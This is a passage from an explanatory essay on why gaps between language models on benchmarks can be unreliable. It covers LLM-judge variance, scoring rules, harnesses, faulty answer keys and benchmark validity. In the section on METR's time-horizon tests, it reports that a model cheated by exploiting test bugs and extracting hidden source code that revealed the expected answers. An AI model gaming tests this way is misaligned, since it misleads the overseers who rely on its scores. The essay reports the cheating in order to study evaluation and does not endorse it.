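When the analysis includes all nine judges, a single judge does not reach a reliability of 0.8 on any task set, however many tasks it scores. When it includes only the six current judges, a single judge reaches 0.8 on every task set except MT-Bench, where it falls just short. One good judge is therefore often enough to separate models that differ as widely as these. A second judge can still help. In the nine-judge results for AlpacaEval 2, two judges scoring 30 tasks are as reliable as one judge scoring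 153.

Anand also found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on a 0-to-5 scale. All 17 were smaller than 0.54, the gap that one judge can detect with MT-Bench's full 80 tasks. But that threshold comes from the nine-judge panel, whose weak and outdated judges helped raise it. If the models differed by as much under both panels, the smallest gap one judge could detect with unlimited tasks would be about 0.47 for the nine-judge panel and 0.29 for the six-judge panel. The median improvement would still be too small to detect, but Anand's figures do not show that all 17 would be.

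As with WHBench, a reliability figure depends on how different the models are. When Anand kept only ten leading models, differences between them accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variance in scores on three of the four task sets. Models ranked next to each other in the top ten were typically about 0.01 points apart, and a single judge would put them in the wrong order 45 to 49 per cent of the time. Much of the spread in the full set also came from the prompt settings. When Anand measured differences between models alone, the nine-judge ceiling for MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

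Human raters also differ in which systems they favor. Anand compared LLM judges with people on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Relative to the real differences between systems, this rater-by-system variance was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Replacing one LLM judge with one person could therefore make a comparison less precise, though this evidence comes from a single dated task and covers only one quality of the summaries.

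The same data show that a consistent panel can still be wrong. Going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The panel's agreement with the experts' ranking of the systems rose much less, from a Kendall's tau of 0.596 to 0.710. Generalizability theory assumes that judges' biases are independent and will therefore average out. A bias that all the judges share does not average out, and the theory counts it as part of the system's quality.

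Anand's study is a single-author preprint, and its data are available only on request. The main judges come from two developers, and the Arena-Hard results are based on 17 tasks. The structure of the error follows from algebra, but other researchers need to confirm the reported sizes.

### Asking which answer is better

Judges may agree more about which of two answers is better than about what score each deserves. Anand tested this by having four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 tasks. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000) and stayed above 0.95 after Anand removed the oldest models. Anand concludes that the low ceilings come from scoring answers one at a time, not from using LLM judges.

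The comparison format introduces a position effect. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first than when the judge saw it second. If A and B were equally good and A's answer always came first, A would win about 54 per cent of the time. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results cancels the effect, but only 15.9 per cent of the papers in Anand's audit controlled the order at all. Subtracting a standard 8.6 points would not be enough, because the effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them.

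Even with balanced orders, a single judge could not detect small differences in win rate. The smallest detectable gap was 19.1 points with 30 tasks, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805. Published papers claimed a median improvement of 7.0 points, and 37 of the 53 claims that Anand collected were too small to detect with the relevant number of tasks.

Anand attributes this to the difficulty of measuring a seven-point effect with a few hundred win-or-lose results, but the published variances suggest that the model-by-judge interaction is responsible. Its variance was 0.0011, which by itself would keep the threshold at 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 points, even with unlimited tasks. This is why 305 extra tasks lowered the threshold by only 0.3 points. The interaction is large compared with the improvements that papers report, although it seems negligible compared with the spread among these systems,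 whose win rates ranged from 10 to 87 per cent. The estimate rests on 11 systems and four judges, so the exact limit is uncertain. Pairwise comparison makes it easier to rank very different models, but distinguishing similar ones still requires more than one judge.

### Severity, halo effects and favouritism

LLM judges can differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 219 points more than the most severe, equivalent to 1.1 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The judges' correlations with the human scores were similar (0.47 to 0.56), so an evaluator who checked only correlations would have missed the difference in severity.

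Severity cancels out when the same judges score both models, but not when the judge changes between them. Switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered essay scores by 133 points on average, equivalent to 0.67 points on a 0-to-5 scale and more than twice A's lead over B. If the evaluator had scored A with the older version and B with the newer one, the change of judge could have produced the whole gap. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 100 essays with each version, as a common reference, removed the false change on average.

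The many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing, can separate severity from quality. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it to study nine LLMs that rated social media comments for hate speech. The model predicts the odds that a rater chooses one score rather than the score just below it:

log odds = property of the text − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that score

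Since severity has its own term, an evaluator can compare texts that different raters scored, as long as the raters' work overlaps enough to link them. The basic model assumes that a severe rater is equally severe towards every text, so it would correct for a judge that is harsh on both A and B, but not for one that is harsh only on B. To correct for harshness towards B alone, an evaluator would need to add an interaction term, such as those Sachdeva and Boudol used to test whether raters treated particular questions or targeted groups differently.

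They also found that raters can agree well even when the scale is faulty. On the question about violence, the nine LLMs had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. But the five possible answers did not work as an ordered scale, because the step to a stronger answer was sometimes easier than the step before it. A gap between two models' average scores on such a scale may not correspond to any consistent amount of the property.

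A judge's severity may also change with the quality of the work. Sunkavalli checked this on four sets of English essays that two trained people had marked. Sunkavalli used one person's marks to sort the essays by quality and the other's to measure the judges' severity, so that errors in the sorting could not create a false link between the two. On two sets, all 11 judges were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Generosity to weak work would make a true gap between two models look smaller, and the reverse would make it look larger.

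Halo effects make one gap between models look like several. If a judge marks accuracy, clarity and completeness together and model A leads on all three, the evaluator may have little more evidence than a single lead would give. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation among a judge's marks after removing differences in essay quality and severity. Asking for each mark in a separate call lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 among six inexpensive judges. Whether LLM judges show more halo than people is unresolved. An initial comparison suggested that they might, but a fairer one on the same essays found that no LLM judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

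Favouritism towards a judge's own model family is the most obvious source of a model-by-judge interaction, but the studies here suggest that its effect is usually small. Anand found that it explained between 0.8 and 4.8 per cent of the interaction variance. In the invented example, even 4.8 per cent would amount to a typical leaning of only about 0.03 points, compared with 0.14 for the whole interaction. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it checked, and its average error was almost identical for that model and the other three. On one of the catalogues it was slightly stricter with its own company's model, but that result is based on 14 items.

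Favouritism can be strong in a particular case even if its average effect is small. The easiest safeguard is to keep judges away from models made by the same developer, as Contreras did. Evaluators can overlook that this gives different developers' models different judges. OpenAI's and Google's judges scored Anthropic's models, while Anthropic's and Google's judges scored OpenAI's. Differences in the judges' severity then no longer cancel when the models are compared, so the evaluator has to estimate and remove them. For two models, choosing all the judges from developers that made neither one avoids both problems.

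The judges should also differ from one another. Among five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them, after allowing for how each judge used the scale. Using the same judge through two providers added almost no independent information. Five judges from one developer may therefore share many biases, but the calculation that five judges are enough to tell A and B apart assumes that they do not.

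### When the judge is part of the test

An evaluator could object that a benchmark can specify its judge just as it specifies its tasks, so a model's score is whatever that judge awards. The judge's leaning towards A is then part of what is being measured, not an error. In generalizability theory, the judge becomes a fixed condition instead of a random one. The model-by-judge variance no longer counts as error, the interval for A and B returns to 0.06–0.54, and one judge is enough.

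This position is reasonable for some uses. A developer who tests each new version of a product with the same judge may only want to know whether the score has changed. A company that uses the judge to filter answers before customers see them cares about that judge's verdicts, including its quirks.

The objection succeeds only for a narrower claim, that A scores higher than B when one fixed judge applies this rubric. The original claim was that A reasons better. A reader who accepts it will expect other competent judges to prefer A's answers too, and one judge's scores provide no evidence about that. Fixing the judge also doesn't correct its factual errors. Fiedler's judge would have misranked Gemma and Qwen on mathematics even if the benchmark had named it the official judge, because the answer key did not depend on its scores.

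A fixed judge also has to stay available and unchanged. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when its provider restricted it as a legacy model. All five model version changes in the study shifted severity by more than chance could explain. If a benchmark defines its scores by a judge that is no longer available, nobody can add a new model on the same terms.

An evaluator can limit the claim to a named group of judges, which is broader than one fixed judge but narrower than every possible judge. Anand's two panels show how much the choice of group matters, since MT-Bench needs 25 judges for one group and five for the other. To compare A and B, the evaluator might choose current LLM judges from several developers. If five of them gave A an average lead of 0.3, the evaluator could say that judges of this kind tend to score A higher on this rubric.

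## Can the scoring rule or the test set-up create the gap?

Five judges from five developers would still apply the evaluator's rubric to answers that A and B produced using the instructions and tools the evaluator chose. A different rubric or different tools could change the gap, and adding judges would not reveal this.

### How a rule stretches a gap

Suppose model A gets each step of a task right 95 per cent of the time and model B 90 per cent. An evaluator who scores individual steps reports a gap of five points. Another evaluator sets ten-step tasks and counts a task as a success only if all ten steps are right. A then succeeds on about 60 per cent of tasks (0.95¹⁰) and B on about 35 per cent (0.90¹⁰), so the gap between the same two models is 25 points.

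This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a model never repairs a mistake. A model that checks its work would fail less often. The gap also depends on the length of the task: it peaks at about 26 points with 13 steps and shrinks to less than one point with 100, because at that length both models nearly always fail.

An evaluator could also measure the length of task that each model completes in half of its attempts, which is between 13 and 14 steps for A and between six and seven for B. "Five points better", "25 points better" and "able to handle tasks twice as long" are all accurate descriptions of A's lead.

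This arithmetic became well known through a dispute about emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues used the term in 2022 for abilities that, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the metric could create this suddenness. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" while continuous ones show gradual progress. If success per step rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent across three sizes of model, success on ten-step tasks rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent, so on a chart the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

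Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some jumps might be real. Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) with tests on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They replaced accuracy with the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and then with the Brier score, which measures how far all its probabilities are from the right answer. On all three measures, performance began to improve markedly only after a model's training loss (its error in predicting text) had fallen below a threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also reports that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not others.

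Du and colleagues' result is consistent with the arithmetic. It shows that a large gap on a steep metric may remain on a smoother one, so the evaluator has to calculate the gap on both metrics.

### Which scale fits the use

Either scale can be appropriate, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that continuous metrics are better. If a model makes ten linked bank transfers and one mistake ruins the whole job, the all-or-nothing rate reflects what the customer experiences. The rate per step is a better measure of how much work the model saves if an accountant checks every entry before it goes through. The evaluator has to base the choice of scale on the intended use, and should explain it before seeing which scale favours which model.

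A pass mark on the 0-to-5 rubric raises the same issue. Suppose A's answers earn 27 fives, 54 fours, 8 threes, 5 twos, 5 ones and 1 zero. B's earn 30 fives, 20 fours, 33 threes, 14 twos and 3 ones. A's average is still 3.9 and B's is still 3.6.

| Rule | A | B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.9 | 3.6 | A by 0.3 |
| Share scoring 5 | 27% | 30% | B by 3 points |
| Share scoring 4 or more | 81% | 50% | A by 31 points |
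| Share scoring 3 or more | 89% | 83% | A by 6 points |
| Share scoring 2 or more | 94% | 97% | B by 3 points |

B's three-point leads could easily be due to chance, but A's 31-point lead could not. A buyer who can use any answer that scores 4 has a strong reason to choose A, but buyers who need perfect answers or mainly want to avoid terrible ones do not. An evaluator who reports only "81 per cent against 50", without explaining why 4 is the right mark, hides from all of them that A's lead depends on the mark chosen.

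### When the rule for cheating decides the result

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success when a model breaks the rules. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

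METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts leaves no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative about a long horizon. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for exploiting the test. The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, best suits someone who wants working software, because an exploit leaves the work undone.

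The rule also affects the order of models. The Decoder notes that METR had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so Sol ranks slightly below it under the standard rule and far above it if cheating counts as success. The first ranking is uncertain because Sol's interval under the standard rule runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes 16. The second, based on the 270-hour figure, is not a fair comparison unless METR also counts any cheating by Mythos Preview as success. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can change the estimates a lot.

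### The same model in different harnesses

A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and collects its answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, from two different harnesses. The benchmark consists of turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and a process called compaction shortened long conversations.

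| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. At the same setting, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds between 36 and 81 points. The choice of harness also changes what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning effort. Effort seems to matter a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, where every score is close to the maximum.

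According to ARC Prize, the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both are worth knowing, but a comparison has to use the same harness for both models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92.

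Astra would probably lead by a wide margin with the other harness too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited retained reasoning and compaction with tripling the company's scores. If these settings tripled Sol's score of 7.8 per cent, it would reach about 23 per cent, still more than 75 points behind Astra. The harness therefore affects the size of this gap much more than the ranking.

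The choice of harness matters more when models' scores are close. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared harnesses (which it calls scaffolds) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that engineers had screened for fairness. Switching harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15. Keeping GPT-5 in its best harness while moving Kimi from its best to its worst would shift the gap by 15 points in GPT-5's favour.

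A harness that suits one model biases the comparison, just as a judge who favours that model would, and adding more tasks will not remove the bias. Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Adapting the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test. But a standard harness can also favour a model that happened to be trained in a similar set-up, so using the same harness for both models does not guarantee a fair comparison.

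Simple question-and-answer tests seem less sensitive to the set-up. Epoch compared four common programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The programs used different prompts, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied these settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, and the differences were not statistically significant. But with so few questions, an unpaired gap between scores like these has to be about eight points to be significant, so Epoch could have missed smaller effects.

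The company that hosts a model can matter more. Epoch ran several openly available models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies, counted technical errors as wrong answers, and found that every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others rejected requests when too many arrived. Amazon's service never received the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so all three reasoning levels performed the same. Hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so a comparison made soon after a release could lower the newer model's score because of its hosts' mistakes. Epoch normally clears such errors before it reports a score on its public results pages.

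Even the number of tasks can differ. According to Epoch, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated two of its models, because of infrastructure trouble. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch itself uses 484. If the 23 missing problems count as failures, a score of 70 per cent on 477 problems becomes 66.8 per cent on the full 500. That drop of about three points is as large as many published gaps between models.

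### Faulty answer keys

A scoring rule can be right for its purpose and still contain mistakes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issue they raised. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems had serious faults in the tests or the problem description.

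The most common fault was that tests required details the problem never mentioned. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function another name failed. Other tests covered extra features. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

The 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the other 362 may contain more faults. The selection also favours finding tests that reject good code over tests that accept bad code, since the latter are more likely to be among the problems a model passes. OpenAI had helped to create the benchmark and competes on it, which is another reason to want an independent audit.

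Eighty-two faulty problems are enough to affect a comparison, since the best published score had risen by 30 problems in six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. A test that rejects correct code lowers every model's score, and if it affected them all equally it would shrink the gap, as with the judge who wrongly fails good answers. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem did not, which it seemed to have memorised from the software's release notes. Such faulty tests give an advantage to a model that has seen the answers.

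OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken, a figure that would rise if the filter missed any faulty tasks.

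Models could pass some of the tasks that the engineers considered broken. The best pass rate had reached 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 tasks unbroken, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete work, but the engineers named this as the main problem in only 9.4 per cent of tasks, or about 69. Lucky guesses or leaked solutions could account for some of the remaining passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

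OpenAI did not publish corrected rankings with either audit, so it is unknown whether fixing the tests would change the order of the models. There is more evidence for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, which left 338.

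Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose and rankings stayed "broadly similar". Digital Applied, a consultancy, concludes in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that a benchmark with many errors can still rank models if the errors affect them all proportionally.

The consultancy's figures don't fit that pattern very well. On the hardest problems, Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48 per cent before the correction and GPT-5.5 scored about 35. Afterwards they scored 75.6 and 72.5. Google's system stayed ahead, but the gap fell from about 13 points to three. Proportional errors would have made the gap grow as the scores rose. The correction may not be the cause, because Google's system had no limit on computing power in the earlier test, the figures come from several sources, and the later ones have margins of error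 of about seven points either way. Still, rankings can stay "similar" while the gap between two particular models changes a lot.

### Rubrics written by models

Some evaluators ask a language model to write the rubric as well as apply it. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, each read a description of a task, wrote a few criteria, and then scored texts that people had already rated. Siro and colleagues also gave two of the models' rubrics to the other models to see whether different models would apply the same rubric in the same way.

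Agreement depended on the kind of text. When the models used Llama's rubric to score replies in casual conversations, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.73 and 0.81. With GPT-4o's rubric, it ranged from 0.39 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. For summaries of biomedical papers, no criterion in either rubric reached 0.2, and several were below zero.

That failure may have occurred because the models were poor judges of biomedical summaries, rather than because models wrote the rubrics. Even when they used human-written rubrics for these summaries, their scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.30 or less. Siro and colleagues also conclude that models understand their own rubrics better than human ones, but the models scored slightly more consistently with human-written rubrics. To measure consistency, they had each model score texts with and without worked examples in its instructions.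 Averaged over all the models and datasets, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71 when the models used model-written rubrics and 0.76 when they used human-written ones.

The differences between the models' rubrics matter more for a comparison. For conversations, GPT-4o's rubric emphasised depth and creativity, while Llama's emphasised fluency and understanding of context. Both are defensible, but a model that produces fluent but shallow answers would score better under Llama's. The study did not check whether changing the rubric changed which system came first. It also used models from 2024, and newer ones may write better rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that showing a model rubrics for similar questions improved the ones it wrote, though they were still worse than those written by people.

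### Re-scoring the same answers

The evaluator in the invented example can check the scoring rule on the 200 existing answers, without running either model again. Before looking at any more results, the evaluator lists the rules that a competent person could defend for the intended use, such as the average, a pass mark of 4 or different weights for the parts of the rubric. The evaluator then applies every rule to the same answers and reports each gap with its paired confidence interval. METR's three estimates for Sol are an example, but for only one model.

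Suppose the rubric has the three parts described earlier, and that A and B earn these shares of the available points:

| Part of the rubric | Weight | A | B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 2 | 76% | 80% | −0.08 |
| Steps | 2 | 76% | 70% | +0.12 |
| Presentation | 1 | 86% | 60% | +0.26 |
| Total | 5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | +0.30 |

Nearly all of A's lead comes from presentation. If the evaluator drops presentation and gives three points to the conclusion and two to the steps, the models tie. With four points for the conclusion and one for the steps, B leads by 0.1. An evaluator who calls the scores a measure of reasoning would struggle to defend a lead that depends on presentation. If A had been ahead on all three parts, it would have led under any positive weights.

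A similar check works for disputed tasks. On a pass-or-fail test, changing the verdicts on one task can change the lead by at most two, because one model can lose a success and the other gain one. A model that leads by 30 tasks therefore stays ahead whatever the verdicts on 14 disputed tasks. If 15 or more are disputed, the evaluator has to look at which model passed each one.

People can also apply a completely different rule to the same outputs. METR (2026) paid four open-source maintainers to review code that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. It concluded that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes that passed the tests. Their reviews covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 problems.

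If re-scoring puts model A ahead under nine rules out of ten, that does not mean there is a 90 per cent chance that A is better, because several of the rules may be nearly identical. A single reversal can be decisive if it comes from the rule that fits the reader's purpose. Choosing the headline rule after seeing all the results creates the same selection problem as when a developer tests many variants and publishes the best.

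Re-scoring the same answers cannot test the effect of the harness, because a different harness produces different answers. The evaluator has to run both models again in each harness, on a smaller sample of tasks if necessary, and should calculate the gap separately for each. ARC Prize has said it will publish results from both of its harnesses on its leaderboard, with clear labels.

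## Does the test measure the named ability, and equally for every model?

Trying different judges, rules and harnesses doesn't change the 100 tasks. If those tasks mostly reward recall, A is ahead in recall. An evaluator can investigate what a test measures by checking which other tests rank models in a similar order, or by looking for tasks on which a model does worse than its results on the other tasks would predict.

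### Same ability, different format

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose an evaluator tests reasoning and knowledge, each by multiple choice and by essays that an LLM judge scores, and gives all four tests to 50 models. The table shows two invented sets of correlations.

| Pair of tests | If ability matters most | If format matters most |
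|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by multiple choice, reasoning by essay | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning by multiple choice, knowledge by multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning by multiple choice, knowledge by essay | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In the first case, the two reasoning tests rank models similarly despite their different formats, and their rankings are less similar to those from the knowledge tests. In the second, a model's result depends more on whether the questions are multiple-choice than on what they are about.

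Contreras included a matrix comparing models' scores on the study's own questionnaire with their scores on the BFI-44, a human personality questionnaire. Both ask a model to describe itself, so a high correlation between them could come from the way models answer questionnaires rather than from the traits the questionnaires are meant to measure.

This kind of analysis needs results from many models. With only A and B, any two tests rank the models either the same way or in opposite ways, so their correlation is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie.

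### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai and colleagues applied this idea to published benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, using up to 1,000 items from each. They then grouped the benchmarks by what each benchmark's makers said it measured. This gave four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

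They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model scored about the same as the median one, and four on which scores depended too much on following the answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models. The table gives their main results for all the models, for those released before October 2024, and for those released later.

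| Comparison | All 53 models | 27 older models | 26 newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation within capability concepts, minus the average within safety concepts | +0.29 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Average correlation within capability concepts, minus the average between them (without summarization) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Average correlation of refusal with over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
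| BBQ accuracy: average correlation with reasoning, minus the average with other bias benchmarks | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.18 |

Benchmarks of the same safety concept agreed with one another much less than benchmarks of the same capability did. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe text), many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore choose a bias benchmark on which its model does well, even though another bias benchmark might rank the model near the bottom.

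Among the capability benchmarks, by contrast, two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. Only summarization could be distinguished from the other abilities. If the evaluator's test of A and B correlated highly with an established reasoning benchmark, that would therefore be weak evidence that the test measures reasoning, because a knowledge test might correlate with that benchmark just as highly.

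Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers, using 37 benchmarks that score each item as right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that assumed each LLM had a single level of ability across both, and another that assumed a separate level for each benchmark. They then tested how well each statistical model predicted whether held-back answers were correct. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one.

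| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate levels |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept, all seven concepts | 0.032 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains are small but support the main results. Separate levels helped slightly more for two reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. They also helped more for pairs with the same safety concept.

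The largest gain is harder to interpret. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. A single tendency to refuse could explain both scores by raising one and lowering the other. But the shared-ability model assumes that an LLM with more of the trait does better on both benchmarks, so it would fit badly even if there were only one trait. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to avoid this problem, but they don't describe doing so for refusal and over-refusal. The gain of 0.062 may therefore show only that the two scores move in opposite directions.

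### How much the scoring format matters

Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks with the same score format produce similar rankings. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they used a regression to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, exact match and LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. They conclude that the use of an LLM judge predicts similarity better than the concept does.

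This comparison can't really separate format from concept, because in their lists every LLM-judged benchmark in this group measures refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use an LLM judge. The comparison also treats reasoning and comprehension benchmarks as sharing a format but not a concept, so the close agreement among capability tests makes format look more important.

The exception is SGBench's multiple-choice task, a refusal benchmark. Its rankings clustered with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and it correlated at about 0.50 with two reasoning benchmarks. This suggests that the format affects the rankings, but the evidence comes from only one benchmark. The item-level analysis also found that assuming separate levels of ability for SGBench and the two reasoning benchmarks predicted answers noticeably better than assuming a single shared level.

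The evidence from bias benchmarks is stronger. Several give separate scores for gender and race. If they measured gender bias and racial bias as distinct properties, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with an average correlation 0.72 higher within a benchmark than across benchmarks. A general tendency towards bias, which models may well have, would not explain this gap, because it should also make scores agree across benchmarks.

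### Why tests with the same label may disagree

Two safety benchmarks can both be well made and still correlate weakly, because they may define safety differently. One might define it as refusing to help with crimes and the other as giving true answers, and a model can do well on only one of them. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that many benchmark makers describe their concepts too loosely for anyone to tell a failed measurement from a different definition. Some useful scores also deliberately combine things that need not rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs of health.

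Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found some support for distinct kinds of safety. They looked for a small number of underlying traits that could explain how 134 models performed on eight safety benchmarks. A single trait explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted poorly. Three traits, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent.

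The first trait is convincing. Two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, and both correlated at about −0.7 with an over-refusal benchmark. All three belong to one trait, with over-refusal at the opposite end, as we would expect if they measured a single tendency to refuse. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to this trait (0.01), so averaging refusal and truthfulness benchmarks would hide which of the two a model is good at.

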